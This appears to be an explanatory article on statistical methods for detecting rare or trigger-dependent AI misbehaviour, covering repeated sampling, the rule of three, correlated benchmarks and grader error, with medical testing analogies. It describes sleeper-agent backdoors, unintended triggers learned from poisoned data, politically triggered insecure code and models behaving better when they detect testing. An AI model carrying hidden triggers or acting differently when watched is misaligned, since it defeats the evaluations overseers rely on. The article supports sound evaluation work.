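# Testing AI Models for Misbehavior That Appears Only Rarely or Under Specific Triggers

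## What it means for a model to misbehave only sometimes

Some AI models behave well in almost every test but misbehave on rare occasions, either by chance or because something specific in the input triggers it. They might give instructions for making a weapon, write code with a security hole, or lie to a user. Developers and outside evaluators usually look for such behavior by sending a model a set of prompts and checking the answers. These tests miss rare failures because they include far fewer prompts than models receive in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put a typical evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of prompts, while models in use answer billions a day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that if a model receives a million prompts a day, each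 with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it will produce one harmful answer a day on average. A test of a thousand such prompts would find no harmful answers 99.9% of the time.

### Why one prompt can get different answers

A language model builds its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then samples one, meaning it picks a token at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance, while at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token. One unusual pick early on can change the rest of the answer, so a model may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth.

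Models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, a setting that should remove the randomness. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses varied because the server processes many users' requests together in batches. The size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds rounded numbers, which slightly changes the results and sometimes changes which token the model picks. When the company rewrote the software to keep that order fixed, all 1,000 responses matched.

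A single answer is one draw from a range of possible answers. Jones and colleagues therefore use a prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the prompt produces a given behavior when the model answers it once. Many prompts have an elicitation probability that is small but not zero.

### A disposition and the behavior that reveals it

Evaluators observe a model's behavior in tests, but they want to know its dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, even if those conditions never occur. Philosophers have argued for decades over what it takes to have one. According to the obvious proposal, the *simple conditional analysis*, a thing is disposed to give a certain response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it underwent the stimulus. For example, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. Lewis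 (1997) states this analysis in *Finkish Dispositions* and then argues against it.

If the glass is packed in foam, it doesn't break when struck, yet most people would still call it fragile. Philosophers call the foam a masker because it prevents the breaking without removing the fragility. If that description is right, the simple analysis is wrong, and surviving a blow doesn't show that a glass is sturdy.

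The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) reports an objection to this description from the philosophers Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen. They argue that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing, and that the simple analysis can handle this. The dispute makes little practical difference to an evaluator testing a model, who has to state the conditions either way. "The model did not write malicious code when asked, with the developer's safety instructions in place" is a finding about the model with those instructions, which play the role of the packing.

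Lewis worried about a stranger case, a disposition that would vanish as soon as anyone tested it, the way a fast circuit breaker cuts the current in a wire. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, could have a similar effect.

A third proposal, from David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, comes closest to how evaluators count. They say a thing has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of the cases where the conditions hold. Dispositions then come in degrees, so one glass can be more fragile than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has a principled way to weigh the endless possible cases against each other. Evaluators face the same problem, and they choose to weight each kind of prompt by how often it comes up.

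### The overall failure rate

With that weighting in hand, the overall rate of failure is a sum over all prompts:

**overall rate = Σ (how common the prompt is × its elicitation probability)**

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give a stricter version in which the model always picks its most probable token. Each prompt then either always or never produces the behavior, so chance affects only which prompt the model receives. Jones and colleagues also allow prompts that produce the behavior with any probability between 0 and 1.

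The rate of misbehavior depends on both the model and the mix of prompts it receives. The mix an evaluator uses, called the *test distribution*, may differ considerably from the mix the model receives after release. Wu and Hilton are concerned that inputs too rare to matter in one mix can become common in another, especially when somebody is searching for them.

### Three models

Suppose an evaluator is looking at three models.

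- Model A fails with probability 1 in 100,000 on every prompt.
- Model B always fails, but only on one prompt in 100,000, and never on the rest.
- Model C fails only when the input contains a certain cue, and the cue never occurs in the test distribution.

The formula gives A and B the same overall rate, 1 in 100,000. C's rate in testing is zero, because the only prompts on which it fails never appear there. The table gives the chance of seeing at least one failure under two ways of sampling 100,000 answers.

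| Model | One answer to each of 100,000 random prompts | 100,000 answers to one random prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 63% | 63% |
| B | 63% | 0.001% |
| C | 0% | 0% |

The first column can't separate A from B, however many prompts are tested, because each prompt returns a single yes or no, and the chance of a yes is 1 in 100,000 for both models. *A combined beta and normal random-effects model* (Molenberghs, Verbeke and colleagues, 2012) gives the general derivation. Let each prompt have its own elicitation probability *p*, with average *μ* across prompts. The variance of a single yes-or-no result is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which comes from chance within a prompt, plus the variance of *p*, which comes from differences between prompts. The sum is always *μ*(1 − *μ*), however *p* is spread. All of the variance comes from chance within prompts in Model A and from differences between prompts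 in Model B, but one answer per prompt reveals only the total, which is the same for both.

Repeating a single prompt can distinguish A from B, but it can take many answers. With A, any prompt will do, and about 300,000 answers give a 95% chance of seeing a failure. This figure comes from the "rule of three", which statisticians use when no failures have been observed. B will fail on the first answer if the prompt is one of its failing ones, and otherwise no number of repeats will reveal the problem. It is more efficient to test many different prompts and then repeat any that fail. If a failing prompt is tried ten more times, B will fail all ten, while A will have a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of not failing at all.

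None of this helps with C, because the evaluator's prompts all lack the cue and C behaves well without it. Collecting more answers from the same mix of prompts won't reveal the misbehavior. To catch C, the evaluator has to change the mix or examine something other than answers.

The difference between the models matters once people start using them. At a million prompts a day, A and B each fail about ten times a day. A's failures can affect any user, but B's repeatedly affect whoever sends the kind of prompt that triggers them, and a person who discovers such a prompt can produce the failure at will. If those prompts become ten times as common, B's failure rate rises tenfold while A's stays the same. If C's cue appears in one real prompt in a thousand, and C fails whenever it appears, C fails a thousand times a day even though testing found no failures.

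Real models mix A and B. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) separates breadth (many prompts, few answers to each) from depth (many answers to the same prompt) and argues that standard safety benchmarks have much more breadth than depth. In a calibration run with 100 answers to each prompt at each temperature, about 5.5% of answers failed at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1. These are averages over prompts, so the 5.5% could come from a few prompts that fail every time.

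Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training. When they looked only at the most probable answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Testing a single answer had missed most of these requests, as well as the difference between the two models.

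### Triggers planted, learned by accident, or absent

A *trigger* is an input, or a feature of the context, that makes a behavior much more likely. Models B and C have triggers and Model A has none. When someone trains a behavior into a model so that it appears with the trigger and otherwise stays hidden, the result is a *backdoor*, and a language model that contains a backdoor and behaves normally without the trigger is a *sleeper agent*, a term that caught on with a set of experiments in 2024. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define it with two branches. For an input *x* and an output *y*, the probability that the model produces *y* is

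**p(y | x) = p_target(y | x), if x contains the trigger**

**p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x), otherwise**

The baseline distribution is the model's ordinary behavior, and the target distribution is usually malicious. Each distribution covers a range of possible answers, so a triggered sleeper agent can still behave well some of the time. If the test inputs never include the trigger, every answer comes from the baseline distribution, as happens with Model C.

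A real trigger is often a range of similar inputs, so a tester has somewhat more ways to set off the behavior than the definition suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained sleeper agents on a five-token trigger and then tried fragments of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the behavior about half the time, while other models needed more of the trigger.

An attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling a developer's training run, by uploading a compromised model to a public repository or leaving poisoned documents on the web for a developer to collect. But a model can also learn a trigger that nobody intended. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 80% were ordinary and 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, such as how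 to make a quick buck. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were when they mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. Nothing in the training data connected fish with get-rich-quick advice. The model had learned to misbehave on subjects other than recipes, but only when the prompt was related to the sea. Even then it mostly behaved well, so a tester would have needed both the right topic and several tries.

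The researchers in that experiment poisoned the data deliberately, though they didn't intend the trigger. Ordinary training data can have a similar effect. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces unwanted behavior in a range of leading and open models to incidental correlations in their training data, such as one between the formatting of a request and the type of task. These correlations arise when developers assemble training sets from many sources.

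DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, is a likely example of a model that misbehaves more often under a specific trigger. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports that the model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added context, and 27.2% of the time when told it was coding for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The second figure deserves some caution because it rests on 250 answers and CrowdStrike tried 121 wordings. The company reports significant effects for several politically sensitive terms, which is better evidence than any single wording. It thinks deliberate sabotage is unlikely and suspects a side effect of political training, but says it lacks the information to tell. Whatever the cause, this trigger only somewhat raises a failure rate that was already high, whereas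 the trigger in the two-branch formula switches the model from one behavior to another.

The remaining case is chance, as with Model A, where nothing in the input explains why one answer failed and the next didn't. From outside, chance can be hard to distinguish from a trigger nobody has spotted yet.

### Errors in the test itself

Measuring any of the rates so far requires recognizing failures. With thousands of answers to check, evaluators use a *grader*, a program or model that labels each response as showing the behavior or not. They measure how well it works by its *sensitivity*, the share of true cases it detects, and its *specificity*, the share of non-cases it correctly clears.

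When failures are rare, a grader's specificity matters more than its sensitivity. If Model A gives a million answers and ten are real failures, a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity will flag nine of the failures, along with about a thousand answers that aren't failures. CrowdStrike checked its grader against a human on 85 answers and reported 91% accuracy, which is adequate for comparing rates near 20% but far too low for measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000. False alarms could also inflate Angell and colleagues' result, since a grader that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 would by itself mark 63% of prompts as harmful after 10,000 tries each. But under the same grader, Olmo-3-7B had a flagged answer on only 17.9% of prompts, so unless the grader errs much more often on Llama's answers, false alarms can't explain most of Llama's 74%.

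Sensitivity and specificity can also describe a whole test, with models as the cases instead of answers. Sensitivity is then the share of models with a backdoor that the test flags, and specificity is the share of models without one that it doesn't flag. Measuring specificity requires *clean models*, comparison models that the evaluator knows contain no planted backdoor. A clean model may still fail by chance or have a trigger it learned by accident, so flagging one isn't always a mistake.

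## What a run of clean tests can and cannot prove

A model that passes every test has an observed failure rate of zero, but its true failure rate may be higher. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) makes the same point about surgery, reminding surgeons who claim zero deaths or complications that the risk could still be as high as 3 divided by the number of patients. The formula also works for AI tests if they meet some demanding assumptions.

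### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, meaning that one result doesn't change the odds of the next. The model passes one test with probability 1 − *p* and passes *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set that probability to 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

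**p ≈ 3/n**

By the rule of three, a model with a failure rate above 3/*n* would fail at least once in more than 95% of runs of *n* tests. A thousand clean tests therefore rule out failure rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, and ruling out rates above one in a million takes about three million clean tests. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The table converts the limit into failures after release. The true number could be far lower, including zero.

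| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Expected failures in a million uses, at the limit | Expected failures in a billion uses, at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 1 |

To show that a model can be expected to fail no more than once over a given number of uses, an evaluator needs about three times that many tests, all without a failure. Current benchmarks are far too small for this. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a clean run on AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 adversarial prompts, cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. A model that fails once in a thousand prompts would pass all 520 about 59% of the time.

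Kaur nevertheless rejects the conclusion that such benchmarks are close to worthless. A clean run is good evidence about common failures, though it is almost no evidence about rare ones. For example, a clean AdvBench run is about 14 times as likely from a model that fails 0.5% of the time as from one that fails 1% of the time. If the two rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, a clean run is only 1.3 times as likely from the better model.

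### How much depends on prior belief

The rule of three doesn't give the probability that this particular model's failure rate is below the limit. Calculating that probability requires Bayesian statistics, which starts from a *prior* (a probability distribution representing beliefs about the failure rate before testing) and updates it with the results. A common choice of prior is the beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which is like having already seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* tests. After *n* clean tests, the distribution becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*), and the expected failure rate is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

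With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), every failure rate is equally likely at the start, and the 95% limit is about 3/(*n* + 1), nearly the same as the rule of three. Statisticians also use Beta(0.5, 0.5) to represent ignorance, which gives a limit of about 1.9/*n*. This is more than a third lower, even though both priors are meant to add no information.

Informative priors can matter much more. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider a new X-ray contrast agent that 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the reaction rate. But the older agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, and someone who expects the new one to be similar might start out 95% sure that its rate is below 0.75%. After the same 167 patients, that person's 95% limit is 0.11%, about a sixteenth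 of the rule-of-three figure. Winkler and colleagues think people should use such knowledge when they have it. AI evaluators have trouble finding an equivalent of the older agent, especially when the worry is a hidden trigger that earlier models may not have had.

How much a run of clean tests proves depends on how often the evaluator thinks a flawed model would fail. Suppose she thinks there's an even chance that a model never fails, and that if it does fail, it fails once in 100 prompts. After a thousand clean tests, she can be more than 99.99% sure that it never fails. If she instead thinks a flawed model would fail once in a million prompts, the same thousand tests raise her confidence from 50% to only about 50.02%, and she would need about three million clean tests to reach 95%.

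Bayesian statistics can also directly give the chance that the next *m* uses will all be clean after *n* clean tests. Under a uniform prior, it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After a million clean tests, the chance of no failures is about one in two over the next million uses and about one in a thousand over the next billion.

### Near-duplicate prompts

These formulas all assume that the tests are independent. Kaur points out that benchmark makers usually write a modest number of templates and reword them many times. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others, so each extra version adds less evidence than an independent test would.

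Statisticians measure this overlap with the *intraclass correlation*, ρ. It is 0 if two versions of a template are no more alike in their results than any two prompts, and 1 if all versions of a template always give the same result. With *m* versions per template, the *design effect* is

**design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ**

and dividing the number of prompts by it gives the *effective sample size*. Take a benchmark of 1,000 prompts, made from 100 templates with ten versions each, and let ρ be 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 prompts are worth about 182 independent ones, and the limit after a clean run rises from 0.3% to 1.6%.

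This is a shortcut. The design effect describes the variance of an average, and Kaur recommends a *beta-binomial* model for the chance of seeing no failures at all. The model gives each template its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution with mean *μ*. At ρ = 0.5, the chance that all ten versions of a template pass is

**(1 − μ)(1 − μ/2)(1 − μ/3) … (1 − μ/10) ≈ 1 − 2.93μ**

Ten independent prompts would all pass with probability about 1 − 10*μ*. Ten versions of one template therefore provide about as much evidence as three independent prompts. The next table gives the results for the whole benchmark at different correlations.

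| Correlation between versions (ρ) | Independent prompts that the 1,000 are worth | 95% limit after a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 293 | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 130 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 100 | 3.0% |

Correlations as high as 0.9 do occur. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation between questions that share a rule averages 0.896 across 30 models, so several thousand questions give only about as much precision as 130 independent ones. In Qiu's *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), scores on 100 math problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 when they came from ten, so the second set was about as precise as nine independent problems. Both benchmarks measure correct answers, and the correlation for rare misbehavior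 could be higher or lower. Outsiders can't easily find out, because none of the nine public disclosures from AI developers that Kaur reviewed reports how strongly its results depend on one another.

Sampling several answers to each prompt creates the same difficulty. According to Kaur, Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model describes 328 prompts with five sampled answers each, and four of the prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. From this, we can estimate that 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts can produce such a response. The report doesn't count the harmful answers, so we can't calculate what share of answers were harmful, which matters more to users. Testers who adapt each question to the model's last answer have to be even more careful, because a hundred such questions make up one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different tester or random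 seed.

Engineers who test safety software have studied the same assumption, that tests are statistically independent. Using a nuclear plant's protection system as their example, Salako and Zhao found in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) that this assumption can make assessments of failure-free software extremely optimistic. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds that the assumption sometimes makes little or no difference, and that a clean record can even justify less confidence than a record with some failures. This can happen because strongly correlated tests can all pass together, while an occasional failure is a sign that the tests aren't all repeating one another.

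### Prompts unlike those in use

Model C passed every test because its cue never appeared in the test distribution. To infer a limit on the failure rate in real use from a clean run, an evaluator has to assume something about how the mix of prompts in use relates to the mix in the test. One could assume that no kind of prompt is more than *k* times as common in use as in the test, which makes the limit 3*k*/*n* after *n* clean tests. With *k* = 100, three million clean tests rule out failure rates in use above 1 in 10,000.

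No value of *k* covers prompts that the test leaves out. If these make up one in a thousand prompts in real use, then in the worst case the model fails on all of them, and three million clean tests are compatible with about 1,001 failures per million uses. About 1,000 of those failures come from the gap in coverage, and only one comes from the limited number of tests.

Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries to measure how far they are from ordinary use. Prompts within the benchmarks scored about 0.18 for textual similarity to each other and about 0.06 for similarity to the real queries. Some difference is natural, since the benchmarks imitate attackers and most users aren't attacking anything. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check how good the imitation is.

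Developers can make a test more like real use by replaying past conversations with a new model, although this method also misses behavior below a certain frequency. Even if the test conversations matched real use perfectly, the model could detect that it is being tested and behave better than it does with users.

### Graders that make mistakes

Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers, of which ten are real failures. A grader with full sensitivity and 99.9% specificity flags all ten and raises about 100 false alarms, so only about 9% of its 110 flags are right. Bayes' rule gives the same result for any failure rate *p*, sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f* (one minus the specificity):

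**share of flags that are right = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))**

With this grader, hardly any large test run would come out clean, even if the model never failed. The grader would have a 95% chance of wrongly flagging at least one response in 3,000 tests, and would wrongly flag about 3,000 in the three million tests needed to rule out a failure rate of one in a million.

An evaluator can try to subtract the expected false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that the statisticians Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

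**true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)**

In the example, the flagged rate is 0.11% and *f* is 0.1%, so the estimate is correctly 0.01%. But the estimate doubles if the evaluator believes *f* is 0.09%, and falls to zero if she believes it is 0.11%. Measuring *f* to within a tenth of its value takes about 100,000 answers that people have confirmed to be harmless, and with that much labeling they could have graded the whole test by hand. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Pinterest, where an AI grader estimates how often users see forbidden content. The paper reports that when violations are rare, false alarms distort the estimate far more than misses do, so the team writes the grader's instructions to keep false alarms down.

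It is usually easier to have people check the flags, since reading 110 answers is far less work than reading 100,000. This removes the false alarms but doesn't recover the failures that the grader missed. If a grader catches a share *s* of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* tests with no confirmed failures is 3/(*sn*), so a grader that catches one in five needs 15 million tests to rule out a failure rate above one in a million. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader about that weak, which checked AI agents handling customers' transactions. When such a grader flags nothing, the evaluator can't put any limit on the true rate without separate labels from people, because a grader that never flags anything would produce the same result.

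Running the grader again doesn't help much either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had AI graders judge each item ten times on the VerifyBench benchmark. The ten judgments provided as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, because a grader that misjudges an answer once tends to misjudge it again.

A grader that has made no errors so far can also be misleading. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Winkler and colleagues put the disorder's frequency at 1 in 250,000. If the false-alarm rate is set at the rule-of-three upper limit, Bayes' rule gives her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. The chance rises to 5.3% with Winkler and colleagues' best estimate of the false-alarm rate, 1 in 14,000. Using the upper limit,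 which seems cautious, made the danger look smaller in this case.

### The argument over ultra-reliable software

Aviation regulators wanted critical aircraft systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Two papers published in 1993 argued that no feasible amount of testing could show that software met this standard.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Observing a single failure would take about 1.1 million years of testing on average with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

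*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) also examines two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, Littlewood and Strigini calculate that developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when the researchers John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so even versions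 written separately tend to fail on the same ones.

Littlewood and Strigini take a Bayesian approach to the same problem. In their example, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and an engineer wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting another million. To reach that conclusion, the engineer must have put the chance at almost 46% before the test began, so the test raised it by only about four percentage points.

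This argument applies only partly to language models. Evaluators can run many prompts at once, so three million tests are much more practical than a million years of flight. Butler and Finelli recognize that some systems can be tested quickly. They calculate a test time of 16 days for a system that receives one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. But language models also answer prompts far more often than aircraft fly, so even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen every day.

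In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini say that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so confidence now depends more on the trustworthiness of the test setup and the *oracle*, which decides whether each output is correct. For a language model, the oracle is the grader. They also say they never set a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical.

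Littlewood and Strigini examine other kinds of evidence that might supply the confidence testing can't, and find each one limited. A development method that has succeeded ten times out of ten still has about an 8% chance of failing next time, if nothing else is known about it. A mathematical proof may contain errors, and it applies to a formal description of the software, which may not match how the software behaves in the world. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but they don't expect it to close a gap of several orders of magnitude. But *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) combines failure-free driving by autonomous vehicles with evidence from their design and verification, and finds that even limited prior knowledge can support useful claims when the targets are less extreme.

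Better-targeted tests can also help. Kaur imagines a testing campaign that would draw harmful behavior from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A clean result would then be nine times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one. It would take about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts to provide equally strong evidence about whether a model fails once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. The percentages are invented, and measuring the 90% figure requires a model already known to misbehave.

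Littlewood and Strigini's most practical advice is to avoid needing such reliable software. Designers can put the safety-critical functions in a small, separate part that is simple enough to check, and surround it with independent protections. British guidelines for nuclear plants took this approach, requiring designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed, however well it had performed in tests.

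## Medical studies of longer, repeated and better-timed testing

Kaur had to invent a figure for the share of unsafe models that a testing campaign would catch. For some diseases, doctors can measure the equivalent figure by testing people who have already been diagnosed from their history. Epilepsy and paroxysmal atrial fibrillation are the closest parallels to a model that misbehaves only sometimes, because a patient with either condition can still have a normal recording.

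Epilepsy is a lasting tendency to have seizures, which are bursts of abnormal electrical activity in the brain. A person still has epilepsy on days without a seizure. Baykan, Dunne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Presence of interictal epileptiform EEG discharges implies increased risk of recurrence* that the official definition lets doctors diagnose epilepsy after a single unprovoked seizure if the patient's risk of another is high enough, usually at least 60% over ten years.

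In atrial fibrillation, the heart's upper chambers beat irregularly. Blood can pool there and form a clot, which may travel to the brain and cause a stroke. The condition raises the risk of stroke about fivefold, according to *Atrial Fibrillation for the Neurologist* (Gokcal, Pasi and colleagues, 2018). It is *paroxysmal* when each episode ends within seven days, with or without treatment. Patients often feel nothing during an episode, so they can't tell a doctor when to test for it.

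Short recordings often miss epilepsy and atrial fibrillation because they cover little time. Doctors test for epilepsy with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which usually records the brain's electrical activity for 20 minutes through electrodes on the scalp. If a patient has one two-minute seizure a month, a 20-minute recording at a random time has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of catching any of it. A standard electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart for about ten seconds, so it will usually look normal in a patient who is in atrial fibrillation 2% of the time.

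### Signs between seizures

Neurologists look for *interictal epileptiform discharges* in a routine EEG because they rarely expect it to catch a seizure. These discharges are brief spikes and sharp waves that appear between seizures in many people with epilepsy. A spike lasts 20 to 70 milliseconds. *Epilepsy Diagnosis When the Routine Ancillary Tests Are Normal* (Mesraoua, Abou-Khalil and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first routine EEG shows no discharges in about half of patients with epilepsy.

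The EEG results below therefore measure how well doctors detect a marker of the disease, which is easier than catching the harmful event itself. The marker only partly predicts later seizures. Baykan and colleagues pooled 22 studies of 4,847 people who had just had a first seizure. Seizures returned in 60% of the people whose EEG showed discharges and in 40% of those whose EEG didn't. Of the 2,061 patients whose seizures returned, fewer than half (975) had shown discharges. Some patients took medication after the first seizure, which might have made the marker look less predictive than it is. But recurrence among people with discharges was similar in the eight studies where patients went untreated until a second seizure.

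Discharges also occur in people who have never had a seizure. *Seminar in Epileptology* puts the rate at 1.74% overall and 0.93% in adults, and notes that some of these may be misread normal patterns. An EEG reader has the same job as a grader. Mesraoua and colleagues list misreading among the most common reasons for diagnosing epilepsy in people who don't have it.

### Repeating the recording

The obvious next step after a normal EEG is to repeat it. *Effectiveness of multiple EEGs in supporting the diagnosis of epilepsy* (1987) reviewed 1,201 recordings from 429 adults, most of whom definitely had epilepsy. Among the patients who showed discharges at some point, 50% did so on the first recording, 84% by the third and 92% by the fourth, and further recordings added little.

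Those percentages leave out every patient whose recordings stayed normal. They show how quickly repeat testing picked up an abnormality in patients who eventually had an abnormal recording, but not what share of all patients had one. Mesraoua and colleagues quote the same figures as if they covered all 429 patients, which makes repeat testing look more effective than it is.

Mesraoua and colleagues also describe a series of 1,078 recordings from 373 patients. The first recording showed discharges in 38% of patients, and repeated recordings raised this to 77%, with little gain after the fifth. If each recording had an independent 38% chance of showing discharges, five recordings would show them in 1 − 0.62⁵, or about 91%, of patients.

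Differences between patients could explain the plateau. If 77% of patients showed discharges on about half of their recordings and the other 23% never showed any, the first recording would still find discharges in 38% of patients. Later recordings would find fewer new cases than if every patient had an independent 38% chance of showing discharges on each recording.

| Recordings | Share found if every patient has a 38% chance each time | Share found if 77% of patients have a 49% chance each time and the rest have none |
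|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% |
| 2 | 62% | 57% |
| 3 | 76% | 67% |
| 5 | 91% | 74% |
| 10 | 99% | 77% |

The last column fits the plateau, and its 49% is close to the 50% that the 1987 study found on the first recording among patients who ever showed discharges. But not everyone in the second series had five recordings; the average was 2.9. Three independent recordings would find 76% of patients, almost exactly the observed total, so the shortfall from 91% could come largely from patients who had too few recordings.

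Patients who have already had one unsuccessful recording provide better evidence that patients differ. In a study that Mesraoua and colleagues summarize, 52 patients with a clinical diagnosis of epilepsy had a second routine EEG after a first one that was normal or inconclusive. The second EEG found discharges in only five of them (9.6%). If the first result had no bearing on the second, the repeat would have found discharges about as often as first recordings usually do. The first EEG had evidently selected patients whose discharges are hard to detect. According to lecture notes from the International League Against Epilepsy (ILAE, 2015), around 10% of patients never show discharges.

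Because some people with epilepsy never show discharges on an EEG, normal recordings cannot rule it out. Suppose a doctor thinks there is an even chance that someone has epilepsy, and that a first EEG detects half of true cases. Ignoring false alarms, one normal recording lowers the probability to one in three. If 10% of people with epilepsy never show discharges, no number of normal recordings can lower it below one in eleven.

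### Recording for longer

A longer recording is more likely to capture a discharge, but each extra hour adds less than the one before. Mesraoua and colleagues report on 200 patients with epilepsy, each recorded for 2 to 24 hours. Discharges appeared in 45% of patients within 20 minutes, 55% within an hour, 64% within two hours and 85% within 24 hours. If each 20-minute stretch had an independent 45% chance of showing a discharge, the figure would have reached 83% after one hour and 97% after two.

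Arima, Faulkner and Mohamed (2012), in *Latency to first interictal epileptiform discharge in epilepsy with outpatient ambulatory EEG*, recorded the EEGs of 180 patients at home for four days. The first discharge appeared within 4 hours in 44% of patients, within 24 hours in 85% and within 48 hours in 95%, so the last two days added only 5%. Doctors can use these figures to decide when to stop recording, but not to estimate how many patients the recording will miss, because the study included only patients whose recordings had shown discharges.

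The delay depended heavily on the type of epilepsy. Half of the patients with generalized epilepsy, which involves both sides of the brain from the start, showed a discharge within 43 minutes. In focal epilepsy, which begins in one area, the median delay was 576 minutes, more than nine hours. A 20-minute test therefore misses patients with focal epilepsy much more often than those with generalized epilepsy.

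An overnight recording helps partly because it is longer and partly because it includes sleep, when some patients' discharges are much more likely. Many people don't fall asleep during a 20-minute EEG. In another study in the same review, which followed 210 hospital patients, 63% of first discharges in focal epilepsy came during sleep, while 66% of those in generalized epilepsy came while the patient was awake.

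### Recording at the right time

Well-timed testing can detect as much as extra testing. Among 170 adults who had an emergency EEG after a first seizure, Mesraoua and colleagues found discharges in 52% of recordings made within 16 hours of the seizure and in 20% of those made later. ILAE (2015) reports a smaller gap, 51% within 24 hours and 34% afterwards.

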